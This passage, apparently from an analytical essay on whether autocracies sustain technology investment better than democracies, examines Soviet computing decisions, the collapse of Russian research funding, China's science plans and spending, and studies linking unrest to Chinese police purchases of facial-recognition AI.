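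*Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) uses declassified party documents to reconstruct the government's options. It could concentrate all its resources on Soviet designs, buy the best foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences, which would come with technical documents, equipment and software. The Ministry of Radio Industry, which built many of the computers, argued that licences would be the cheapest and fastest option, and its view prevailed. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had already told a party congress in 1966 that buying patent rights abroad would save hundreds of millions of roubles on research.

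Cappiello describes the government's decree of 30 December 1967 as the moment when it diverted resources from Soviet computer research and made itself dependent on the West. Bodrova and colleagues, who had access to the text, disagree with Cappiello about what the government intended. Ministers set aside foreign currency for machines and licences, but they also planned a large increase in Soviet production, with new factories, research institutes, training and a network of computer centres. On paper, this was the long-term, well-funded national programme that an autocracy should be good at running.

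The Soviet government soon changed its economic and social priorities and sharply cut the planned funding, and spending on new construction fell well below target. In 1968 the Soviet Union made one twenty-second as many computers as the United States and trailed it by a factor of 65 in computing power.

The choice of a foreign model also remained open for two more years. Officials first hoped for a partnership with French companies, but no usable proposal resulted. They then considered licences from Siemens in West Germany and ICL in Britain, whose designs resembled System/360 and cost less. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Mikhail Kirillovich Sulim*, the designer Bashir Rameev and Sulim, a senior official in charge of computing, proposed in the second half of 1969 to drop compatibility with IBM and work with ICL. Kuzminskiy (2023) reports that by then Dorodnitsyn also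 opposed copying System/360.

They lost, and the government settled on System/360 at the end of 1969. Levin gives practical reasons for the choice. The foreign currency for an ICL or Siemens licence had not come through in time, whereas IBM's manuals were so widely available that Soviet bookshops sold translations of some. More delay would also have held up work already under way. He argues that the decision was sound because the European companies later fell further behind IBM, but he isn't a neutral witness, since he had favoured System/360 from the start.

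Sulim later said that the country had chosen the wrong path. The alternative he had proposed in 1969 was a British design, although people often cite his remark as a verdict in favour of purely Soviet ones. Nobody can say whether a Soviet design would have done better. The institutes had talented engineers but no common plan, very little software and no agreement on whose machine to build.

In 1971 the Soviet computer industry exceeded its plan by 14% measured in roubles, largely by counting parts that factories in the same ministry supplied to one another and by making extra small machines. The plan called for 20 R-20s, one of the new IBM-compatible models, but the factories made five. In 1972 the Ministry of Radio Industry shipped machines without software, and six R-20s that went to another ministry's organisations stood unused. The R-20 cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32,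 an older but more powerful Soviet computer.

### The network that nobody would fund

The Soviet plan for a national computer network failed at an earlier stage. Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, proposed a chain of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and economic planners in peacetime. Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military refused to share its facilities with civilians.

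In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a larger civilian scheme, later known as OGAS. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals, linked by telephone lines. The network would have let planners track the whole economy in real time. In 1965 the leadership preferred a reform by the economist Yevsey Liberman, which gave factories more freedom and which he promised would cost no more than the paper it was printed on. According to e-flux's *The Great Accelerator*, interest in Glushkov's network revived only when Soviet leaders heard about ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet developed.

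CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes how Glushkov went to the Kremlin on 1 October 1970 to ask the Politburo, the party's highest body, to fund a national computer network. The finance minister opposed him. The BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) reports that the minister argued that computers could already switch hen-house lights on and off, and that the country didn't need a national network. According to rumour, his real worry was losing power to the Central Statistical Agency. The party leaders rejected the proposal, and Glushkov campaigned for it for another 12 years. A few cities got small local networks.

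Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes repeated failed attempts to build a Soviet computer network between 1959 and 1989, and credits ARPANET's success to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration. In this case, the democratic government was more willing than the autocratic one to keep funding a technology with no immediate return. But the comparison is a bit unfair to the Soviet finance minister, because ARPANET began in 1969 with four computers, while Glushkov wanted to rebuild the management of an entire economy. Rejecting the full scheme was defensible, but it is harder to defend the failure to build and test a small version.

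### Money, organisation or political choice?

Lack of money explains part of the failure in computing. The government cut the funds for its own 1967 programme and didn't provide the foreign currency for licences. It later spent much more. *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* (Przhijalkovskiy) reports substantial investment in the IBM-compatible series, including four new factories, and the industry's annual output eventually reached 3 billion roubles. Even so, *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) cites 1985 estimates that the Soviet Union was 10 to 15 years behind the West. Western export controls contributed to the gap, but they don't explain why a ministry would deliver a computer without software.

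Organisation explains more, because no one below the very top was responsible for whether a customer ended up with a working computer. The Ministry of Radio Industry assembled the machines, the Ministry of Electronics Industry made the components, and other ministries were meant to prepare the buildings. The R-60, planned as the most powerful model, missed its 1972 tests because the electronics ministry had no suitable components ready. Each ministry could report success against its own targets while the overall programme fell behind.

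But rockets and bombs also needed many ministries to cooperate, and the leadership forced them to. It could have done the same for computers. Bodrova and Kalinov blame the ministries' habit of putting their own interests first and the leaders' failure to see how much computing would matter. The leaders' failure was a damaging error of political judgement, because they had accurate reports of the lag.

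Soviet leaders could also rescue only a few programmes at a time in this way, because giving one project top priority means taking the best engineers and materials from others. The Soviet record therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual one, namely that an autocracy can concentrate resources on a technology its leaders already consider vital. In the 1960s Soviet leaders recognised the obvious importance of missiles but misjudged civilian computing, whose importance was harder to see.

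The finance minister's objection also resembles the problem in selectorate theory. Glushkov's network might have benefited the whole economy, but it threatened the positions of a few people whose support the leadership needed. They didn't have to face voters, but they still had reasons to block a long-term investment.

### The fall after 1990

In the late 1980s the government tried to make research institutes earn their keep through contracts with industry. In 1988 the institutes of 18 industrial ministries completed 2.6 times as many contracts as in the previous year, but the average project cost half as much. Institutes raised their prices and chose short, easy jobs, often based on work they had already done, while long-term research suffered. Then the whole system collapsed. Boesman gives official figures for Russia:

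| Year | Research spending (billion 1989 roubles) | Share of GDP | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10.9 | 2.03% | 1,227,000 |
| 1991 | 7.3 | 1.43% | 1,079,000 |
| 1992 | 3.2 | 0.74% | 985,000 |
| 1994 | 2.9 | 0.84% | 641,000 |
| 1996 | 2.6 | 0.86% | 573,000 |

Real research spending fell by 76% in six years, mostly in the first two. The number of researchers fell by 53%, so spending per researcher fell by about half. Boesman's summary describes the 76% as a cut in government funding, but his table gives the figure for research spending from all sources. Government funding probably fell further, because the state budget paid for about 79% of research in the Soviet Union in 1990 and 58% in Russia in 1996. Those shares would imply a real cut of more than 80%.

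Economic collapse is the most common explanation. Dezhina and Graham's *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (2002), for example, blames it for the damage to Russian science. The table's figures imply that GDP shrank by about 44% between 1990 and 1996. If research had kept its 2.03% share, spending would have fallen by the same 44%, to 6.1 billion roubles. It actually fell to 2.6 billion, so the government and industry were also giving research a much smaller share of GDP.

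A slump can reduce that share too, because governments short of revenue cut whatever they can postpone. In the early 1990s the Russian government paid out only one-half to two-thirds of the research money it had budgeted. Gokhberg and colleagues add that the government kept the Soviet "residual principle", under which science and education received what was left after higher priorities were funded. Industrial and farming lobbies had more influence in the new parliament than scientists did. Soviet research funding had grown for so long because the economy grew and defence was privileged, not because any rule protected science.

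The end of the arms race removed that privilege. Defence accounted for nearly 43% of Russian research in 1991 and 26% in 1994. Applied to Boesman's totals, those shares imply that defence research fell by about 76% in three years and civilian research by about 48%. Defence accounts for a little more than half of the total fall. But civilian research shrank by more than the economy did, so the end of the Cold War can't be the whole explanation either.

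Regime change doesn't fit the timing of the fall in Russian science funding well, although someone who believes in an autocratic advantage could argue that free elections caused it. Spending fell by a third in 1991, and the Soviet Union existed until that December, but it was already breaking up and elections had become competitive. By the mid-1990s, research took a smaller share of GDP in most other former Soviet republics than in Russia, including several firmly autocratic ones such as Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. These republics had done much less research to begin with, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that low research funding didn't require democracy.

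Formerly communist countries in Central and Eastern Europe also cut their research systems severely. Central planning, which had paid for research that factories didn't want, ended in all these countries. Once managers had to cover their own costs, they stopped buying it. In Russia, enterprises' investment of all kinds fell by 73% between 1991 and 1995.

Central planning had also left research with almost no other source of money. In 1990 the state budget and centralised funds together covered about 97% of Soviet research spending. In the United States the federal government paid for about 34% in 1996. Even a 76% cut in federal funding would have reduced the American total by only about a quarter, if companies had maintained their spending. A country with one funder can have very steady research spending for as long as that funder is solvent and willing to pay.

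The collapse is a problem for the steadiness claim even if autocracy didn't cause it. Soviet research staff kept growing through Stalin's death, Khrushchev's removal and several later changes of leader, an achievement that a personal dictatorship might not have matched. But a government planning a fifteen-year programme also has to consider whether the regime will last. If an autocracy never cuts research while it survives but has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the programme has a 26% chance of losing its sponsor before it finishes. The true probability can't be estimated from the Soviet collapse alone. A comparison that covers only autocracies' stable years would leave out the risk of collapse.

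## The Chinese record: plans, interruptions and the rise in research spending

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so China's record includes no change of regime like the Soviet collapse that interrupted Russia's. In its first three decades in power, the party wrote ambitious science plans, twice cut science budgets by roughly half, and for several years stopped universities from admitting students. Under the same regime, research spending has risen from 0.7% of GDP to 2.8% since the early 1990s.

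### The 1956 plan and the years of disruption

China's first long-term science plan covered 1956 to 1967 and contained 57 tasks, from farming and medicine to semiconductors and computers. In *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, the historian Zuoyue Wang (2015) argues that the plan was a compromise, although official Chinese accounts present it as the work of a united, far-sighted leadership. Mao Zedong distrusted China's leading scientists, most of whom had trained in the West, while his premier, Zhou Enlai, wanted their help. The decision in early 1955 to build an atomic bomb gave both men a reason to plan.

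About 600 specialists spent four or five months in a Beijing hotel turning proposals into a plan. They argued over whether practical tasks or scientific disciplines should set the priorities, and officials insisted on tasks. Some scientists feared that basic research would suffer, and with Zhou's backing they won a separate task for it. The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, recently back from the United States, persuaded the planners to put missiles ahead of aircraft, since a missile flies only once and its materials don't have to be as good as an aircraft's.

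By 1963 officials believed that 50 of the 57 tasks had met their 1962 goals, although they recognised that those goals matched the state of the art in the 1940s. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. Soviet help had mattered a great deal. Some 700 Soviet specialists reviewed the plan, and Moscow supplied sample rockets before it withdrew its advisers around 1960.

Meanwhile, the same leaders were damaging the workforce that the plan relied on. In 1957 Mao's Anti-Rightist campaign sent hundreds of thousands of intellectuals, including many scientists, to labour camps or punished them harshly in other ways. The Great Leap Forward, his 1958 drive for rapid industrialisation, ended in famine. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Government Expenditure on Scientific Research* shows the effect on budgets in yearly totals from 1953 to 1999, not adjusted for inflation.

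| Year | Government science spending (billion yuan) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.06 | First five-year plan |
| 1957 | 0.52 | Anti-Rightist campaign |
| 1960 | 3.38 | Great Leap Forward |
| 1962 | 1.37 | After the famine |
| 1965 | 2.72 | Recovery |
| 1968 | 1.48 | Cultural Revolution |
| 1971 | 3.77 | Cultural Revolution |
| 1980 | 6.46 | Market reforms |
| 1999 | 54.39 | Market reforms |

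Research spending fell by 59% between 1960 and 1962 and by 46% between 1965 and 1968. It passed its 1960 level again in 1971, or in 1975 if a category that first appears in the 1969 figures is excluded. Spending fell in nine of the years between 1953 and 1981, then rose every year until 1999 before adjusting for inflation. In real terms it fell in 1988 and 1989, when it grew by about 6% a year while consumer prices rose by roughly 18% a year.

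The second big fall came during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, when Mao turned students and workers against party officials and intellectuals. According to the Sun Journal, no new undergraduates entered university from 1966 to 1969, and the ban on graduate students lasted until 1977. Budget figures don't show this damage, because by 1971 the science budget was larger than before the disruption, even though the country was training hardly any new scientists.

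The bomb and missile programmes survived, as the coalition example would predict. Wang describes them as the part of the 1956 consensus that lasted through the turmoil. *Evolution and Features of China's Central Government Funding System for Basic Research* (Bai, Wu and Yang, 2021) describes the decade as one of stagnation for science as a whole.

Mao, rather than an election, interrupted Chinese science in these years, and the party couldn't restrain him. China was then closer to a personal dictatorship than to rule by a party with regular procedures, so the episode is strong evidence against the idea that autocracies in general have an advantage, but weaker evidence against an advantage for those run by well-organised parties.

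### The 863 Program

In March 1986 four senior scientists proposed a national programme to catch up in high technology. Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, approved it, and it became known as the 863 Program after the year and month. When asked what it would cost, the physicist Wang Ganchang suggested 200 million yuan a year, according to Xinmin (2019). The leadership approved 10 billion yuan, when the whole state budget was about 200 billion. *Biotechnology in China* explains that this sum had to last 15 years, so it came to about 670 million a year, more than three times Wang's figure.

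The programme apparently never received much of the money. CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001) reports that a science ministry official put total spending over the 15 years at 5.7 billion yuan. That is 57% of the approved sum, and inflation had made each yuan worth much less. The ministry's figure may leave out the programme's defence projects, in which case the true shortfall was smaller.

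Even so, the 863 Program is good evidence that the party could sustain a long programme. It continued through three five-year plans and Deng's retirement. In 2001 the government promised it another 15 billion yuan over five years, more than two and a half times what the official said it had received in the previous 15 years.

### Spending targets, missed and met

In 2006 the Chinese government issued a science plan that ran to 2020. Its main spending target was 2.5% of GDP for research, and the five-year plans set interim targets.

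| Plan | Target for research spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–15 | 2.2% of GDP by 2015 | 2.06% |
| 2006–20 and 2016–20 | 2.5% of GDP by 2020 | 2.40% |
| 2021–25 | Growth of more than 7% a year | 10% a year |

The 2015 target was the only economic or social target China missed in that five-year plan, the South China Morning Post reported. In December 2018 the head of the state planning agency admitted that the country was behind on research again, according to Zhao (2018). But these misses were small and don't show a lack of effort. Research spending rose by 11.8% in 2018. Its share of GDP rose only from 2.15% to 2.19% because the economy grew almost as fast in money terms, as Caixin Global's *Charts of the Day* (2019) shows.

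The missed targets show the limits of the government's control over research spending. Companies did most of the research, and the government had no simple way to make them reach a national ratio. It fell further short on its own contribution. The 2006 planners wanted governments to supply 40% of the country's research money during the 2010s, but the government share fell from about 40% in 2000 to about 20% in 2019. When the pandemic strained public budgets in 2020, government science spending fell while total research spending rose by 10.2%, according to the bureau's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2020* (2021).

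The 2006 plan's results were better than its spending record. The planners wanted China to be among the top five countries for patents and scientific citations, and by 2020 it ranked third for patents filed at all three main patent offices and second for citations. The plan also included 16 large engineering projects. Those with a clear goal and the state as the customer, such as crewed spaceflight and Earth observation, made good progress. The chip project went badly, and China's trade deficit in integrated circuits more than doubled in the decade after 2005.

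### AI plans and chip funds

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The plan had no overall budget, so ministries, local governments and companies had to fund it.

The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 is more about using AI than inventing it. Its best-known target is more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) traces the initiative's aims to the 2017 plan. She reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half.

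Chinese labs have come close to the frontier with far less computing power. In Luong's comparison of 2025 models, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. This gap is consistent with the claim that autocracies get better results for their money, but does not establish it. Luong leaves open whether China's focus on cheap, open models is a strategic preference or an adaptation to American chip controls. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, also grew out of a private hedge fund, so its work is hard to credit to the 2017 plan.

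The state has played a much larger part in chips. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan from the finance ministry, state companies and other investors. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. Under Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, the country was supposed to supply 70% of its own core components and key materials by 2025. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, finds that China made large gains in electric vehicles and communications equipment but still has a serious gap in high-end semiconductors.

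Some of the chip effort failed outright. Officials in Wuhan backed a company called HSMC, which planned to invest about 128 billion yuan in advanced factories. It dismissed its staff in 2021 without having produced chips commercially. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the Big Fund's president.

The government then raised its largest fund yet. An elected government might have dropped the programme after such a scandal, so the new fund supports the claim that autocracies invest more steadily. But the United States had sharply tightened its export controls in October 2022, and a democracy cut off from advanced chips would also have had a strong reason to persist.

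The plan for 2026 to 2030 is too new to have results. Boullenois and colleagues describe the policy around it as an "industrial policy of everything", covering everything from mature industries to components, services and frontier technology. AI is a central part of it, and public bodies and state-owned companies now buy new products to create demand for them. The leadership also wants more basic research, and in April 2026 Xi called for stronger central planning of it. But Poo (2026), in *China’s new initiative on basic research*, notes a continuing debate over whether anyone can plan disruptive discoveries. Chinese scientists and officials had a similar argument in 1956.

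### What China spent in 2025

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, according to official figures published in October 2026. This was 8.2% more than in 2024 and equal to 2.8% of GDP. *超3.9万亿元！我国研发经费投入规模持续加大* (Liu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the fullest breakdown.

Companies performed 77.4% of the research in China, almost the same share as in two rich democracies, the United States (77.6%) and Japan (78.9%), and more than in a third, Germany (68.2%). This figure understates the state's influence because it counts research by who performed it, regardless of who paid, and includes state-owned companies.

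Basic research received 7.2% of China's research spending. This share stayed near 5% for decades and is still less than half the American share, which was about 17% in 2018. It is rising, and spending on basic research grew by 13.3% in 2025. According to Bai and colleagues, the central government is the main funder of basic research and paid for about half of it in 2019.

Government science spending, a budget measure that doesn't exactly match research and development, rose by 4.4% to 1.32 trillion yuan, about half the growth rate of total research spending. Local governments accounted for 66.1% of it. Because provinces and cities have their own industries to promote, the usual picture of one central planner choosing a direction doesn't fit well.

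### Has China overtaken the United States?

The OECD (2026) estimates that China and the United States each spent about a trillion dollars on research in 2024, but which country spent more depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. The 2025 figures imply that China spent about 3.63 trillion yuan in 2024. The United States spent $1.01 trillion.

| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | Chinese spending | Share of American spending |
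|---|---|---|---|
| PPP for 2024 | About 3.5 | $1.04 trillion | About 102% |
| PPP for 2020 | About 4 | $0.91 trillion | 90–95% |
| Market exchange rate | About 7.2 | $0.50 trillion | About 50% |

The OECD's figure of 50% for China matches the average 2024 exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Its release gives the rate as 6 yuan, which would put China at 60%.

The 2024 PPP is the natural choice for comparing what each country's money could buy at home that year. It gives a higher figure for Chinese spending than the 2020 PPP does, mainly because American prices rose faster than Chinese prices between those years. But PPPs measure prices across the whole economy, not the price of research. If Chinese researchers' pay kept rising while cars and food got cheaper, the 2024 rate makes Chinese research look cheaper than it was, and the 2020 rate could be more accurate.

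The exchange rate is the right conversion rate for imports such as chips, but it moves for reasons unrelated to research. In October 2026, Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026) converted the 3.93 trillion yuan to $584.5 billion. At the 2024 exchange rate, the same spending would have been about $546 billion.

A country that buys some research inputs at home and some abroad falls between these figures. Suppose a quarter of China's research money went on imports priced in dollars. Combining the 2024 PPP and the exchange rate then gives

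0.75 × 102% + 0.25 × 50% = 89%

so a modest share of imports is enough to put the United States back in front. For frontier AI, with its large chip bills, the figure would be lower still.

The OECD had planned to revise its estimates on 30 September 2026. A later version of the release has the same figures and dates the next update 31 March 2027, so 102% remains the current estimate. By contrast, China's statisticians rank the country second to the United States.

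The trend also depends on how the currencies are converted. At exchange rates, Chinese research spending rose from 8% of the American level in 2004 to 44% in 2014, but only to 50% in 2024, partly because the yuan weakened. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (Ostertag, 2026) uses PPP and finds that Chinese spending has grown by more than 12% a year after inflation since 2004, over three times the American rate.

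Research spending as a share of GDP needs no currency conversion, and in 2024 it was 3.4% in the United States and 2.7% in China. That counts against the claim that autocracies spend more relative to their economies, although China is catching up. Chinese companies are gaining too. Ostertag's think tank, ITIF (2026), compared business research in nine advanced industries, adjusting for the size of each economy. American companies led in eight of the industries in 2014 but had lost the lead in four of the nine by 2024.

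### Waste in industrial policy

Large totals can include a lot of poorly spent money. Boullenois and colleagues find that China now gets less from its capital than it used to. Company profits and private investment have weakened, and research spending is growing more slowly in key sectors. The central government is cutting redundant local subsidies and merging some of its guidance funds, the state-backed funds that invest in favoured industries, which suggests that local governments had not been spending well.

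The US Chamber of Commerce represents companies that compete with Chinese ones, so its reports aren't neutral. But Xi has also complained about duplicated investment. The importance of local money makes duplication likely, because a provincial leader gains from having a chip factory in his own province even if the country already has too many.

Subsidies also give companies a reason to misreport. Stuart and Wang (2016) found that more than half of the Chinese companies in their sample had given materially different profit figures to two government agencies to benefit from official incentives. The study covers profits rather than research budgets, but companies that misstate their profits to get public money may also misstate their research spending. Some of the 3.93 trillion yuan could therefore be ordinary business spending reported as research.

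The policy may have succeeded despite the waste. In the same report, Boullenois and colleagues found that the number of products in which China accounts for more than half of world exports rose from 192 in 2021 to 315 in 2024. A government may accept ten failed companies to get one world leader. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what households and other companies would have done with the money, which export figures don't measure.

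### What explains the rise?

Most of the increase in China's research spending came from the growth of its economy. According to Bai and colleagues, spending rose from 15.95 billion yuan in 1991 to 2.214 trillion in 2019, or about 139-fold. Over the same period, research rose from 0.72% of GDP, the 1991 figure in CSIS's *Is China a Global Leader in Research and Development?*, to 2.24%, or about 3.1-fold. Since spending equals the research share multiplied by GDP,

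139 ≈ 3.1 × 45

If the share of GDP spent on research had stayed at 0.72%, research spending would still have risen about 45-fold, without adjusting for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, GDP growth accounts for about 77% of the increase and the rising share for the rest.

That economic growth took off after the party gave markets, private companies and foreign trade more room, so it is hard to credit to state control, although party rule could still deserve some credit. China also began far behind, with a research share in 1991 that was less than half of Canada's, and it could buy, license or copy technology that richer countries had already paid to develop.

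The rising share is better evidence of a deliberate effort, but the state didn't supply most of the extra money. China's Ministry of Science and Technology reports in *Outline of S&T Activities* that research spending nearly tripled between 1999 and 2004, while government science funding doubled. Science's share of government spending fell from 4.1% to 3.8% over those years. In 2025 companies accounted for 73.7% of the increase in research spending.

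The state influences company research through tax breaks, cheap loans and its ownership of many companies. It can also frighten companies, as it did during its campaign against technology firms that began in 2020. No one can separate these influences with data from a single country.

Regime type explains even less of the difference in science policy between the Cultural Revolution and the decades that followed. China was a one-party state throughout, and its scores for coalition size hardly changed, as Gallagher and Hanson pointed out. The party's leader changed, as did what he wanted from scientists and how open the economy was. A method that forecasts Chinese AI spending only from the absence of elections would have predicted the same science policy under Mao as under Deng.

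The long rise also took place in unusually easy conditions. China's economy has grown every year since 1991, so its research system has never faced a slump like the one that destroyed Soviet research funding. The closest test was the pandemic in 2020, when the government cut its science spending but companies kept the total growing.

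## Political control as a reason to buy AI: evidence from Chinese firms

In the coalition example, a small ruling group would pay for a surveillance system that a large one would refuse. If real regimes behave this way, autocracies have a motive to fund at least one branch of AI, even when their rulers are impatient and self-interested. China is a good place to test this because its police forces buy facial recognition from private companies, and the finance ministry keeps a database of the contracts.

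Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI-tocracy* that repression and innovation in China reinforce each other. Unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, which makes later unrest less likely. The contracts also help the suppliers develop more software, including products for private customers. If both effects hold, autocratic rule could itself sustain innovation in this technology.

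### Unrest and police purchases

The economists used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They combined these with nearly 3 million procurement contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial recognition companies, all from government databases. These companies had 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could handle at least 30 million faces.

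For each prefecture, the level of government below a province, they estimated

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

"AI-tocracy" found that a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest in a Chinese prefecture was associated with an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in police purchases of AI. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. This looks like a response to unrest, since a prefecture that was just modernising its police would have bought steadily.

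A local economic shock could still cause both unrest and purchases, so the economists also used weather as an instrument. Bad weather can keep protesters at home, but it makes little difference on days when nobody wants to protest. They therefore combined each prefecture's weather with a record of whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24, so 0.20 to 0.25 is the safer estimate.

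The police seem to have used the facial recognition they bought. They also ordered more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and a year after buying facial recognition they hired fewer officers, with a larger share in desk jobs.

The systems also seem to have worked. Weather that usually favours unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger. AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals made no clear difference. The measure of unrest depends on news reports, so a police force that kept reporters away would look more successful than it was. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive events.

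These findings support a self-sustaining cycle less than they seem to. If unrest prompts purchases and the purchases prevent unrest, demand should weaken as the systems succeed. Demand would last only if officials kept buying upgrades because they feared future unrest. They may well do so, but purchases in the data rose after unrest and then faded, which is poor evidence of steady investment.

### From police contracts to commercial software

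The economists measured the effect on innovation by following companies before and after their first police contract from a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, these companies had released about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the 10 were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

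Any government contract can bring money, prestige and political connections. The economists therefore compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in prefectures that also had unrest. The table shows how many more products companies released in the two years after a police contract than after a contract from another public body, with standard errors in brackets.

| How the study identified unrest | Controls for company and contract size | All software | Commercial software |
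|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events | No | 9.8 (3.4) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| Observed events | Yes | 4.0 (3.8) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| Predicted from weather | No | 7.5 (1.9) | 3.2 (1.0) |
| Predicted from weather | Yes | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.6 (0.6) |

Controlling for size cuts the effect by roughly half or more, and the estimate using observed unrest is no longer distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues consider these controls arguably too strict, because the money from a contract is one of the ways it helps a company. But if money is the main channel, a large order from a democratic government should help just as much. The effect specific to police work is probably closer to two commercial products than to five.

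Working for the police could increase or reduce a company's development of commercial AI products. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) point out in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* that a company can train an algorithm on police street footage and reuse it in a product that tracks shoppers around a store. But police work also takes engineers away from building commercial products.

One study compared two groups of companies that all had police contracts. One group worked for prefectures with an above-median number of surveillance cameras per person, and so probably had access to more footage. Over three years, these companies released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2%, and 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. The companies in the high-camera group were older and better funded to begin with, but their output had not followed a different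 trend beforehand.

The companies with less footage also released more commercial software after their contracts, about 5.8 additional products over the same three years. On these figures, extra data accounts for about a quarter of the rise at the data-rich companies (1.9 of 7.7 products).

Both studies count registered software releases, which is a generous measure of innovation. *AI-tocracy* describes the products as mostly small inventions using a frontier technology. It also cautions that Chinese AI innovation does not stem mainly from repression, and that the data can't show whether work on facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI. Only 14% of the companies in the sample won a government contract.

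### Do autocracies want it more?

Evidence from China alone can't show that a democracy's police contracts would have a different effect. *AI-tocracy* compares the Chinese case with innovation that the American and Israeli militaries have supported. Regime type could instead change how much of this technology a government wants, but testing that requires a comparison between countries.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, especially from China and especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the study found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other frontier technologies from China. This is some of the clearest evidence that regime type predicts demand for surveillance AI. Fear of unrest gives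 these governments a reason to use AI, but most of them import a finished product, which saves them the cost of developing it.

Democracies buy surveillance tools too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and police databases in China. They expected regimes to differ strongly in the features that make abuse possible, such as weak oversight and pooled government data, but found these features in both democracies and autocracies. The six cases were hand-picked, and the comparison doesn't measure how much each government spends.

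The Chinese state also invests in AI companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds backed companies with weaker records than private funds did, yet those companies grew faster afterwards. Private investors often followed the state. Among AI companies with both kinds of funding, 71% got government money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI. The brief adds that nobody yet knows whether the resulting innovation was worth the cost.

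### What unchecked power costs

Karpa and colleagues accept that surveillance data can help AI research, but they weigh this benefit against the harm that censorship and political control do to scientists. Censorship blocks or slows access to information, and political control limits which questions researchers can pursue. They rely mainly on earlier studies of innovation under autocracy, so they argue for a likely net effect without measuring it. They also show that China had overtaken the United States in the number of AI publications by 2019, but was only about level with Germany or Britain in applied AI papers in leading journals.

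Those publication figures are now old, but the prediction based on them is still useful. China was expected to take the lead if progress depended mainly on large datasets, and the United States to keep it if progress required another breakthrough in ideas. Neither condition covers computing power, which has since become a main constraint on Chinese labs.

The Chinese state gives companies police data, but it can also block their plans. After Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in 2020, the authorities stopped its affiliate Ant Group's stock-market listing and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports that regulators took three years to declare Alibaba's "rectification" complete.

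In February 2021 China introduced antitrust rules for online platforms, and strict enforcement against the largest ones followed. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, compares 41 industries in which those platforms had been active with 127 others between 2020 and 2022. Monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Early-stage funding shrank most, and founders moved away from business models that resembled the big platforms'.

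Total investment could have stayed the same despite a relative fall of this size. Suppose each group of industries received 100 investments a month before the rules. If investors then moved 13 of them from the exposed group to the other, the exposed group would receive 87 and the other 113. That is a relative fall of 23%, but the total would still be 200. The researchers found little sign that investors had moved their money abroad, but it could have gone to other Chinese industries.

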